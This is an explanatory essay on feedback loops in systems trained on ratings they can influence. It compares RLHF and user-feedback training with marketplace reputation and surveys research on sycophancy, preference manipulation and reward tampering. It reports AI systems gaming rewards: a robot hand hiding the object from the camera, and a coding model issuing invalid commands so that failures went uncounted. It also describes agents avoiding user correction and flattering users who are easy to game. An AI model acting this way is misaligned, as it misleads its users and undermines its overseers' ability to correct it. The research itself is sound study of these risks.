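# Feedback loops when systems are trained on ratings they can influence

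## How ratings become training signals, and how the rated party can affect them

Many AI systems learn from ratings. A person or another AI model scores the system's outputs, and training adjusts the system so that its later outputs score higher. Online marketplaces work similarly, in that buyers score sellers and the scores influence which sellers later buyers choose. In both settings, the rated party (the person, firm or AI system being scored) can improve its ratings by doing better work, but also by influencing the rater (the person or AI system giving the score), for example through flattery or the prospect of revenge.

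Ratings affect which sellers prosper and how the next version of an AI system behaves, so whatever earned good ratings in one round becomes more common in the next. If influencing the raters helped earn those ratings, that influence becomes more common too, and the next ratings may come from people it has already affected. Economists have studied such loops in marketplaces for decades, and machine-learning researchers began studying them more recently.

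### From one rating to a new model

When a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, the chatbot's policy, the rule it has learned for choosing outputs, produces a summary. A rater gives the summary a thumbs-up or ranks it above another one. Software turns that judgment into a training signal, a number that the training procedure pushes the system to increase. Often the judgment first passes through a reward model, which learns from past ratings to predict what rating a new output would get. Training shifts the policy towards summaries like the one that scored well. The developer then puts the new policy into use, and raters judge its outputs, which earlier ratings helped to shape.

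Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of turning ratings into a training signal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early use, in which a person watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot and picked whichever looked more like a backflip. About 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, were enough to teach the robot to backflip. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. A reward model trained on these comparisons gives each answer a score r, fitted so that the probability of a contractor preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 +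 e^(−z)). Equal scores imply a 50% chance of preferring A, and a lead of two points implies about 88%. The policy, which is the language model being trained, then learns to raise its score, less a penalty for moving away from its starting point. OpenAI could repeat the ranking and training on each new policy, but most comparisons in this project came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the feedback loop had barely started.

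The feedback loop runs faster when the raters are the product's own users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes, among other attractions, that user feedback costs a company nothing to collect and tracks what keeps people coming back. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on the heart emojis that users attach to about 0.1% of its chatbot's messages. The policy that gave predicted hearts the most weight drew 28% more of them in a live test, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The reward model also gave lower scores to some proper refusals, since people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. The loop is faster still at Cursor, which makes a code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*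 (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can turn users' reactions into a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours, so users can encounter the effects of their own ratings within the day.

Some developers replace the human rater with an AI grader, a model that rates its own outputs or another model's. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, in training GPT-4, OpenAI used classifiers built on GPT-4 itself to check whether outputs broke human-written rules. An AI grader is cheap and doesn't tire, and nobody can pressure it by threatening its livelihood. But it repeats its mistakes whenever the same input appears, and when a developer builds the grader and the graded system from one model, both may well miss the same errors.

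A marketplace reputation system affects how sellers behave and which sellers remain, without a central training procedure. After a sale, the buyer rates the seller, and the platform adds the rating to a public score. Later buyers may pay more to sellers with good scores or pass over those with bad ones. Sellers notice what earns good scores and do more of it, while those who never earn good scores lose trade and may leave.

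### Ways to raise a rating

A language model can earn better ratings by giving better answers, just as a restaurant can earn better reviews by cooking better food. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human rankings to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labelers may prefer an answer for reasons other than its quality, so a second finding is stronger evidence of improvement. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, the trained models added information that wasn't in the text about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Other ways of raising a rating leave the quality it should measure unchanged or lower it, and researchers call these gaming the rating.

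The simplest way for a rated party to improve its ratings is to hide faults. For example, the seller of a used car might wipe away oil that would have revealed a leak. In OpenAI's early experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera. It appeared to be grasping the object, so the evaluators approved. OpenAI solved the problem without changing the evaluators' standards, by adding lines to the picture that made depth easy to estimate.

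Flattery can raise ratings without hiding any of the work. A tutor who praises weak essays, for example, can get good evaluations from pupils. AI researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling raters or users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of it. Han and colleagues report a milder, related behavior in Meta's experiments, where the chatbot began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" when training put too much emphasis on earning hearts.

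A rated party can also choose or reward its raters. A café might offer a free dessert for a five-star review, or invite only its regulars to write reviews. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away and leave an audience with extreme views. If those readers' clicks are easier to predict, the score improves even though the recommender has not become better at serving anyone.

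The rated party can go further and change what the rater wants or believes, so that the same person judges differently. For example, a wine merchant can sell his cloudy stock by persuading customers that cloudiness is a mark of quality. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse her later requests for junk food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, it can get a higher reward by soothing her worries about her health than by holding her to her diet. Alice would end up content and rate the assistant accordingly, though she might have been horrified by that outcome when she gave the instruction.

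Raters may also fear retaliation, which is harm that the rated party does to a rater because of a bad rating. On eBay, sellers could once respond to a buyer's bad rating by giving the buyer a bad rating. For AI systems, the example is still hypothetical. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) lists ways a language model might pressure a person into doing what benefits the model, including guilt-tripping and threatening to withdraw from the conversation.

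The last route bypasses the rater's judgment and alters the record. For example, a restaurant owner might persuade a review site to delete a complaint. Cursor's training pipeline used to discard every example in which the coding model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Jackson and colleagues found that the model had learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded failures didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by scoring invalid commands as failures.

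### Mistaken, exploited and changed raters

A bad rating system need not involve any influence. Raters misread, tire and differ in taste: the contractors who trained the reward model for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. If such errors are random, they weaken training without turning it against its purpose. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest case. Let a rating equal true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Among outputs whose rating lies some distance above the average, true quality lies above its own average by that distance times

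Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When noise in the ratings varies as much as quality does, an output rated two points above average is, on average, one point better. Pushing for higher ratings still improves quality, but only by half the increase in ratings.

A fixed flaw that a policy can exploit behaves differently. To measure the effect without paying for vast numbers of human judgments, Gao and colleagues let one large "gold" reward model stand in for the humans. It labelled comparisons, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and the researchers optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking what the gold model thought of the results. The gold score first rose and then fell. For the method that samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating, the curve was

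R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. True quality peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Simple noise of the kind just described cannot produce a fall, so something in the learned reward models was open to exploitation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall has appeared in methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model.

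So a fixed flaw does more damage the harder a developer optimises against it. But because the gold model has not changed, the developer can limit the damage by stopping early, or correct the reward model by asking the original raters, who can still recognise bad answers, to rate the new outputs. Where the flaw lies in what the raters can see, as with the robot hand, new ratings will help only if the raters have a better view.

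None of this works as well once the raters' preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories and rates his first exposure to one at −100. That exposure turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that trains on Bob's ratings as they arrive has a total reward of zero after two exposures and a positive total from the third onward, even though Bob would originally have wanted none. Asking him for new ratings at this point makes matters worse, because they reflect his changed preferences. The loop reinforces itself because the system's influence changes the rater, whose new ratings then reward more influence.

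Driving some raters away has a similar effect on the group as a whole. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a shift in who the users are from a shift in what a given user likes, and either one alters the ratings that the next version learns from. Fear can also alter ratings without changing opinions, if a buyer who has suffered retaliation once keeps quiet the next time. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) draws a similar boundary between gaming a reward function and tampering with the process that produces the reward. Influencing a rater is not wrong in itself. A good teacher also changes pupils' standards, and the arithmetic of Bob's case gives no way to tell the teacher from the conspiracy channel.

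### Sellers and language models

Sellers and language models are closely comparable in how ratings select their behaviour. Good ratings bring a seller more trade, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a model good ratings, regardless of how those ratings came about. Manipulation can arise this way without anyone planning it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an incentive, which exists whenever a behaviour would raise the reward in training, from an intent to act on it. A seller may stumble on a charming phrase that brings in five-star reviews and keep using it without asking why it works. A model may produce a similar phrase through random variation, and training on the outputs that raters liked can then reinforce it.

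The comparison with marketplace ratings is weak when it comes to fear of retaliation. A seller can know a buyer's name and address and can rate the buyer in return. A paid annotator earns the same wage even after ranking a model's answer last, and the model cannot retaliate. Users may have a little more at stake, at least emotionally, since the hearts that Meta collected clustered partly in conversations where people were bonding with the chatbot. That is still quite different from a buyer's fear for their own reputation.

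The incentive to influence raters also depends on the time horizon. An eBay seller can plan years ahead and consider the value of loyal or intimidated customers. In the training that Ouyang and colleagues describe, each episode consisted of one prompt, one answer and one reward, so within that procedure an answer's reward did not depend on how it affected the rater's later ratings. Longer conversations and repeated retraining on fresh user feedback weaken this protection. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* associates stronger incentives with two conditions, longer horizons and the system's power to affect people.

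Evidence about sellers therefore cannot simply stand in for evidence about models, and each kind of research on the loop supports different conclusions. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions. Everitt and colleagues note that their causal diagrams can prove that a system has no incentive to tamper with its reward, but not that it has one, because an arrow means only that one quantity may depend on another. A worked example with numbers, such as Bob's, can show that influence is advantageous, but only for those numbers.

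Marketplace records show how people rate over many years and many sales when money and reputation are at stake. But they omit the opinions of people who left no rating, which makes it hard to tell satisfied buyers from cautious ones. Experiments that change a rating rule for only some participants can isolate the rule's effect on human behaviour, but they don't show whether a language model would respond to the same rule.

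Training experiments study the model directly, usually in settings that researchers have designed to reward gaming the ratings. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they built their simulated news service so that users' tastes would shift; their finding is how much more those tastes shift under one learning algorithm than under another. Williams and colleagues used language models to simulate users, and argue that the simulated feedback is plausible for certain minorities of real people. Such experiments show that a training method can produce manipulation, but provide little evidence of how often it does so in practice. Experiments with AI graders partly avoid this problem because the rater they study is an actual AI grader rather than a stand-in for a person, but their results apply to people only by analogy.

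Companies' accounts of their own products come closest to showing the loop in operation, with real users and commercial pressure, but the companies choose what to disclose. Meta, for example, published its chart of predicted against actual heart rates without the numbers. Finally, tests of remedies can show that a design reduces the distortion in the setting tested, but not that it will do so elsewhere. Krueger and colleagues' remedy removed the problem in their simplest tests but did not work well in their simulated news service.

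## Models of a learner that can change its raters

Suppose that a chatbot's only choice is how much to flatter its users, x, and that people who receive more flattery come to like it more, so that their taste for flattery is t = 1 + 0.25x. Their rating of the chatbot is tx − x²/2, where the second term represents annoyance at too much flattery. Before launch, t is 1. For any fixed t, the rating is highest at x = t, so a developer who treats taste as fixed sets x to 1. This raises t to 1.25, so when the developer collects new ratings and retrains, x rises to 1.25. Further rounds give 1.31 and then 1.33, where the process settles because x = 1.33 produces a taste of 1.33.

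The users end up with a third more flattery than they originally wanted, even though each retraining responds correctly to the latest ratings and no one ever tries to change the users.

### Where retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supply a general theory of such processes. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that judges a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write θ for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when that model is in use, and ℓ for the loss, a number that training tries to make small. A model θ_S is stable if it is the best response to the data that it produces itself:

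θ_S = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_S)} ℓ(Z; θ).

A model θ_O is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate faces the data that the candidate itself would produce:

θ_O = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ).

In the flattery example, x corresponds to θ, taste is the data, and the loss is the negative of the rating. The stable point is x = 1.33. Substituting 1 + 0.25x for taste before maximising makes the rating x − x²/4, which peaks at x = 2. This is the optimal point, and a learner that plans for its influence on taste chooses it.

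| Flattery x | Taste it produces | Measured rating | Value by original taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (taste before launch) | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1.33 (stable) | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 2 (optimal) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

"Optimal" here refers only to the developer's measurement. As the measured rating rises from 0.75 to 1.00, the value to users, judged by their original taste, falls from 0.50 to zero, the same as they would have got with no flattery.

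Whether retraining settles depends on three constants. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as parameters or data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

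ε < γ/β,

and that each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. In the flattery example β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so the distance shrinks fourfold each round, from 0.333 to 0.083 to 0.021. If taste were 1 + x instead, ε would be 1 and retraining would give 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Some systems have no stable point at all. If the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

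Knowing that retraining converges helps little in predicting what a planning learner would do. With taste 1 + εx, the stable point is 1/(1 − ε) and the optimal point is 1/(1 − 2ε). Perdomo and colleagues find the same pattern when predicting a biased coin whose bias responds to the forecast. At ε = 0.5, retraining settles at 2, while a planning learner would choose unlimited flattery. The two points are close together only when influence is weak. A further theorem bounds the distance between them by 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. At ε = 0.25, with flattery restricted to between 0 and 2, this bound is 1 and the actual distance is 0.67.

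The theory assumes that a given model always produces the same data, regardless of how long it has been in use or what came before it. In the example, this means users adjust fully before the next retraining, and their taste returns to 1 if the flattery stops. Real users may adjust slowly or never recover. The convergence proof also requires a loss that is strongly convex in the parameters, which rules out ordinary neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this requirement by letting the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters, and also uses repeated retraining to look for a stable point.

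At the stable point of 1.33, the chatbot's estimate of taste matches the users' actual taste, so a check of its accuracy would find no error, and a developer might wrongly conclude that all was well. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can actively shape the data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

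### Learners that plan for their influence

The planner that chooses 2 has an incentive that the retraining developer lacks. Everitt and colleagues locate such incentives using causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's decisions, its rewards and other quantities, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can have an incentive to influence a quantity only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that quantity, to a reward. In a chatbot that learns from its users, one such path runs from today's answer, through the user's standards, to tomorrow's rating. Everitt and colleagues use the term "feedback tampering" for an agent improperly influencing the feedback that trains its reward function.

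Their example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises its total observed reward sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. A second agent evaluates every plan with its current reward function and predicts that a correction would change its later behaviour. It avoids the squares that change rewards, but it also avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Removing the incentive to inflate the reward can therefore leave an incentive to avoid correction.

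Everitt and colleagues define tampering in the grid by conditions the designer expected to hold, such as the agent not walking around the user. Without those conditions, the same moves would be ordinary play.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask when a learner can steer what it learns about its own goal. Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the advice of whichever parent the child asks. The child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if banking is the right goal, and 1 for becoming a doctor if medicine is. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this process riggable, because the learner's policy changes what it can expect to learn. If instead the parents are certain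 to agree but the child doesn't know on what, asking either one only reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.

A learner that can rig the process may accept a sure loss to do so. Suppose asking the mother subtracts 1 point under either goal. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from becoming a doctor. But asking the father would have scored higher by both the banker's standard (10 against 9) and the doctor's (1 against 0).

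A process can also fall between the two, so that a learner cannot rig it on average but can still influence it. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other colour wins instead. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the expected goal doesn't change. But the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

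For systems that learn from ratings, the most instructive case is one where the agent avoids asking. In a grid version of the career example, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent has this information. As long as it asks neither, its goal remains an even mixture of the two careers. It therefore goes straight for the banker's money, which scores 4.9 points under that mixture but −0.1 by the parents' standard, when 0.9 was available. An AI system with the same incentive would avoid situations in which a rater might correct it, and the missing ratings would look like an absence of complaints.

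Armstrong and colleagues also find that a learning process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable, so protecting it fully requires settling a great deal in advance. This conflicts with retraining products on user feedback, because a developer who collects new ratings to correct mistakes gives up some of that protection. The conflict is most serious for an agent that knows, or has learned, how its actions change the feedback. Armstrong and colleagues assume such knowledge in their formal results, and it's unclear how much of it a chatbot trained on single answers would acquire.

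### Why a short horizon is only a partial protection

Researchers have disagreed about whether training for immediate reward removes the incentive to change raters. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two sides by separating three effects of the horizon, the number of steps over which a system counts reward. First, a system with a short horizon cannot carry out influence that takes many steps. Second, influence it can carry out may still not increase its total reward, because the losses come early and the gains come late. Third, a short horizon can instead strengthen the incentive, because it leaves out the long-run losses that influence causes. A recommender that counts only the next click will always choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can account for the loss of the user's trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer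 horizons.

They also prove a result about a person with two possible sets of preferences, where one action by the system permanently moves the person from the first set to the second. If the average reward available after the change exceeds the best average without it, the change is worthwhile over a long enough horizon, however much reward the system loses at first. The proof assumes that the person's reactions are predictable and that the reward at each stage is judged by the preferences the person has at that time.

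An answer can also influence the rater before they rate it, for example through a confident tone. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare RLHF, in which people judge finished outputs, to rewarding a system by the rater's final state of mind. Under that rule, persuading the rater can increase the system's reward even if the system optimizes only its immediate reward.

A learning algorithm can also reward something other than what its designer told it to maximise. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would learn to pursue it more often than chance. They tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by one point. An agent that counts only the current reward should always defect, just as a chatbot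 that counts only its current rating should not try to influence how its raters score it later.

Simple learning algorithms almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although each learner was still trained to maximize only its current reward, cooperation often became the most common behavior, especially in large populations. Learners that happened to cooperate had higher rewards when the procedure compared scores, so they were copied.

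Cooperation also appeared without any such selection. Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even though Krueger and colleagues had set it to ignore the future. An agent that has been cooperating mostly plays rounds that follow cooperation, where rewards are higher. Its estimate of the current move's reward therefore includes a benefit that the previous move produced.

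A developer who releases several versions of a chatbot, waits, and keeps the one with the best ratings is running a similar selection procedure. Suppose three versions flatter by 1, 1.33 and 2, and each serves its own group of users long enough for the group's taste to adjust. Their ratings are then 0.75, 0.89 and 1.00, so the developer keeps the version that flatters most, even though none of the three needed to plan. Short-horizon training removes one reason for a system to change its raters, but selecting on later ratings can still favour versions that have changed them.

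In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, the additional shift in users appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. A weak system might therefore pass a test that a stronger one trained in the same way would fail. Hiding the incentive to change users from one algorithm also doesn't guarantee that it will stay hidden from the next.

### Flattering only the users who reward it

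A system can also gain from flattery without changing anyone, if it can tell users apart. Suppose that honest answers please 60% of all users. Flattery pleases 90% of the 2% who are gameable, meaning that harmful means can lead them to give positive feedback, and 40% of everyone else. The share of pleased users under each policy is then:

- honesty for everyone: 0.60;
- flattery for everyone: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.41;
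- flattery for the gameable only: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.606.

Training on ratings strongly favours honesty if a system must treat all users alike, but it favours targeting gameable users once the system can recognise them. This happens with a planning horizon of one step and no change in anyone's tastes, so limits on planning offer no protection here. Williams and colleagues studied this problem experimentally by training language models on simulated users, only 2% of whom were gameable.

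The system doesn't have to recognize gameable users perfectly. If a user has a probability q of being gameable, flattery pleases them with probability 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q), which exceeds 0.6 when q is above 0.4. A system that spots every gameable user can mistakenly flatter about 3% of the others before it loses its advantage.

The change would be hard to see in overall ratings. The overall share of positive ratings differs by only 0.6 percentage points between honesty and targeting, and a comparison would need more than 50,000 ratings of each version for that gap to reach two standard errors. Among the gameable users, the share rises from 60% to 90%. A developer who looked only at the average would see a tiny improvement and would probably welcome it.

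A system that flatters only gameable users can come to flatter everyone if its audience changes. When gameable users make up more than 40% of those who remain, flattering everyone scores higher than honesty, even for a system that can't tell which users are gameable. A system like Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service could increase the share of gameable users by driving some readers away. In that simulation, a single type of user typically dominated the audience after a few hundred steps.

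### How preference training amplifies agreement

So far the examples have taken for granted that raters reward flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences will increase agreement with a user's false belief. The usual RLHF objective, with its penalty for moving away from the starting policy, has an exact solution. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^{kr}, where r is the answer's reward and k is the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If p is the starting probability of an agreeing answer, the change in that probability is

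p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^{kr} over agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Training increases agreement exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀.

The effect of training depends on how often the model agrees at the start. If every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, every correcting answer earns 0, and k is 1, a model that initially agrees half the time will agree 73% of the time after training, while one that initially agrees 2% of the time will reach only 5%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model with firm knowledge of its own is largely unaffected. Under light training, agreement rises or falls depending on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average reward. Under heavy training, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can make agreement rise even when correcting answers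 have the higher average.

They trace the difference in rewards back to the people who compared the answers. It depends on the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged over pairs of such answers. A few corrections that raters strongly prefer can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are about −0.09, so light training would reduce agreement even though raters favour it in most pairs.

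Shapira and colleagues measured how often agreeing with a user's mistake earns a higher reward than correcting it. They took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. Because the researchers told the model to agree or to correct, the share might be different for answers a model gives without such instructions.

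Other evidence casts doubt on preference training as the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured several kinds of sycophancy at successive stages of training. On a benchmark of opinions, every model family agreed with users more at the end of training than at the start, but the preference stages contributed little or none of the increase. On factual questions, sycophancy was already high before any of the later training. By contrast, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of 17 models in which alignment tuning, a broader category than preference training, amplified sycophancy.

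These findings are compatible with the formal result, which only specifies the conditions for amplification. If rewards favour correction on 60 to 70% of questions and agreement on the rest, average behaviour may change little even when behaviour on particular questions changes a lot. The theory is a reason not to treat sycophancy as an automatic product of RLHF.

The raters in this model also stay the same. It describes one round of training on a fixed bias, like the first step in the flattery example, so it doesn't show whether the bias grows. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person is more likely to share the mistaken belief. They did not test this, but user feedback usually comes from the person who wrote the prompt. If the conjecture is correct, replacing annotators with users would strengthen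 the bias even before any user had changed.

### Earlier or later preferences

Judging whether influence has made a person worse off requires a standard, but the person's own preferences change over time, so the judgment depends on which ones are used. Carroll and colleagues represent this by assigning a separate reward function to each state of mind a person could be in. If no single policy is best under all of these functions, the mathematics doesn't determine which policy is best for the person.

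The advantage of judging a system by people's earlier preferences is that it gets no credit for satisfying wants it created. But this standard can also trap people. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, although he might have come to question them on his own. Serving earlier preferences can also lead to harmful change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life once he had it. A system that serves the ambition pushes him into lasting unhappiness.

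People often trust judgments made in hindsight because later preferences can draw on experience that the earlier person lacked. Yet a system scored only by the final judgment can use any means to produce a favourable one. Scoring each moment by the preferences held at that moment gives the earlier preferences some weight, but over a long enough period the later ones can outweigh them, as they did with Bob and the conspiracy theories. Another option is to use the preferences the person would have had if the system had never acted. That protects natural development but gives up on helping anyone to improve on it, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

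In the flattery example, the dispute matters little for the planner's choice of 2, which is too high whether judged by users' original taste or their changed taste. Users with the original taste of 1 want flattery of 1. Users whom the planner has changed have a taste of 1.5 and want 1.5, and they would value 1 exactly as highly as the 2 they receive. The planner chooses more than either group wants because part of the flattery serves only to keep users' taste raised. The two standards do conflict at the stable point, where users with a taste of 1.33 get exactly what they want but their earlier selves would have preferred 1.

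Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that can settle cases like the planner's. It allows a policy only if every version the person could become would rank it at least as high as the system doing nothing. It also excludes a policy if another ranks higher for at least one version and lower for none. If flattery can range from 0 to 2, the rule allows any level from 1 to 1.5 and excludes 2. In Bob's case, however, it allows the system only to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful.

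Krueger and colleagues suggest a way to avoid choosing a standard. They would rather remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences than give it an incentive to preserve them, because preferences should be free to change in response to good arguments and evidence. A user could then change their mind after an honest answer without the system being rewarded for it. But the system would also have no reason to attempt the deliberate, beneficial influence that people seek from a teacher.

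## Models of raters who pay a price for a bad rating

A rater whose tastes nobody has changed may still give a misleading rating, or none at all, if an honest one costs too much. Suppose a buyer receives a broken lamp. Giving an honest bad rating is worth v to her, because she values candour or wants to warn others. Against this she must weigh the chance π that the seller retaliates, multiplied by the harm h that retaliation would do, and her own dislike g of hurting the seller. A bad rating is better for her than silence if

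v > πh + g.

The right-hand side is the reflected cost, which is the harm to a rater from giving a bad rating. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) includes complaints from the rated party, the loss of future cooperation and guilt in this term.

Let v be 3, h be 8 and g be 0.5. If the chance of retaliation is 25%, the reflected cost is 2.5 and the buyer rates honestly. If the chance is 50%, the reflected cost is 4.5 and she says nothing. She needs a further reason to praise the lamp, such as a good rating in return. If that rating is worth 2 to her and she loses 1 by lying, she gains 1 from false praise. This is better than silence, and also better than the 0.5 she would gain from honesty with a 25% chance of retaliation.

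### What silence and false praise do to the record

Two hypothetical sellers each make 1,000 sales, of which 200 go badly for the first and 100 for the second. Satisfied buyers leave a good rating 70% of the time. Dissatisfied buyers leave a bad one 10% of the time and otherwise stay silent. The first seller then has 560 good ratings and 20 bad ones, and the second has 630 and 10. Their success rates differ by 10 percentage points, but their displayed shares of good ratings differ by less than 2.

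| Behaviour of buyers | First seller's score | Second seller's score | Ratings received |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rate honestly | 80.0% | 90.0% | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| Most dissatisfied buyers stay silent | 96.6% | 98.4% | 580 and 640 |
| Many dissatisfied buyers praise falsely | 97.1% | 98.6% | 700 and 700 |

In the last row, 10% of dissatisfied buyers still complain, but another 60% leave praise. The scores barely change from the row above. However, when dissatisfied buyers stay silent, the worse seller has fewer ratings for the same number of sales, and false praise removes that difference.

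### Threats

The risk of giving a seller a bad rating depends on what the seller can see, and when. *Privacy-Enhanced Reputation-Feedback Methods to Reduce Feedback Extortion in Online Auctions* (Goodrich and Kerschbaum, 2011) models a sale that disappoints the buyer, Alice, while the seller, Bob, has no complaint about her. In its numerical example, receiving a good rating is worth 5, receiving a bad one is worth −5, and giving the rating one believes to be correct is worth 3. If Alice rates first and gives Bob a good rating, he gives her one too and she ends up with 5. If she rates him honestly, she ends up with 8 if he responds fairly and −2 if he retaliates. Her expected payoff from honesty is therefore higher only if the chance of retaliation is below 30%.

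Bob can exploit this by telling Alice beforehand that he is vindictive. Goodrich and Kerschbaum find that he loses nothing by doing this, even if Alice turns out to be satisfied. The threat fails if the platform hides each rating until both people have rated, because Bob can no longer make his rating depend on hers. But he can still refuse to rate, which keeps her rating hidden unless the platform sets a deadline.

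### How ratings inflate

Hiding ratings does not reduce a rater's dislike of hurting someone. In Filippas and colleagues' model of an online labour marketplace, the reflected cost grows with the harm a rating does. High-quality workers produce good work with probability q_H, and low-quality workers with probability q_L. Employers always give good work a good rating. After bad work, an employer can report the truth, which brings a benefit b, or give a good rating anyway. The next employer sees only the worker's latest rating, infers from it how good the worker is likely to be, and pays accordingly.

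A bad rating therefore costs the worker Δw, the difference in pay between workers with good and bad ratings. A fraction c of that loss falls back on the employer who gave the rating, and c varies between employers. An employer lies if

b ≤ cΔw.

Let θ be the share of high-quality workers, k the share of jobs that turn out badly, and p the share of employers who report bad work truthfully. Then

Δw = θ(1 − θ)(q_H − q_L)² / (k − pk²).

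The marketplace is in equilibrium when the share of employers who prefer honesty at this level of loss equals p.

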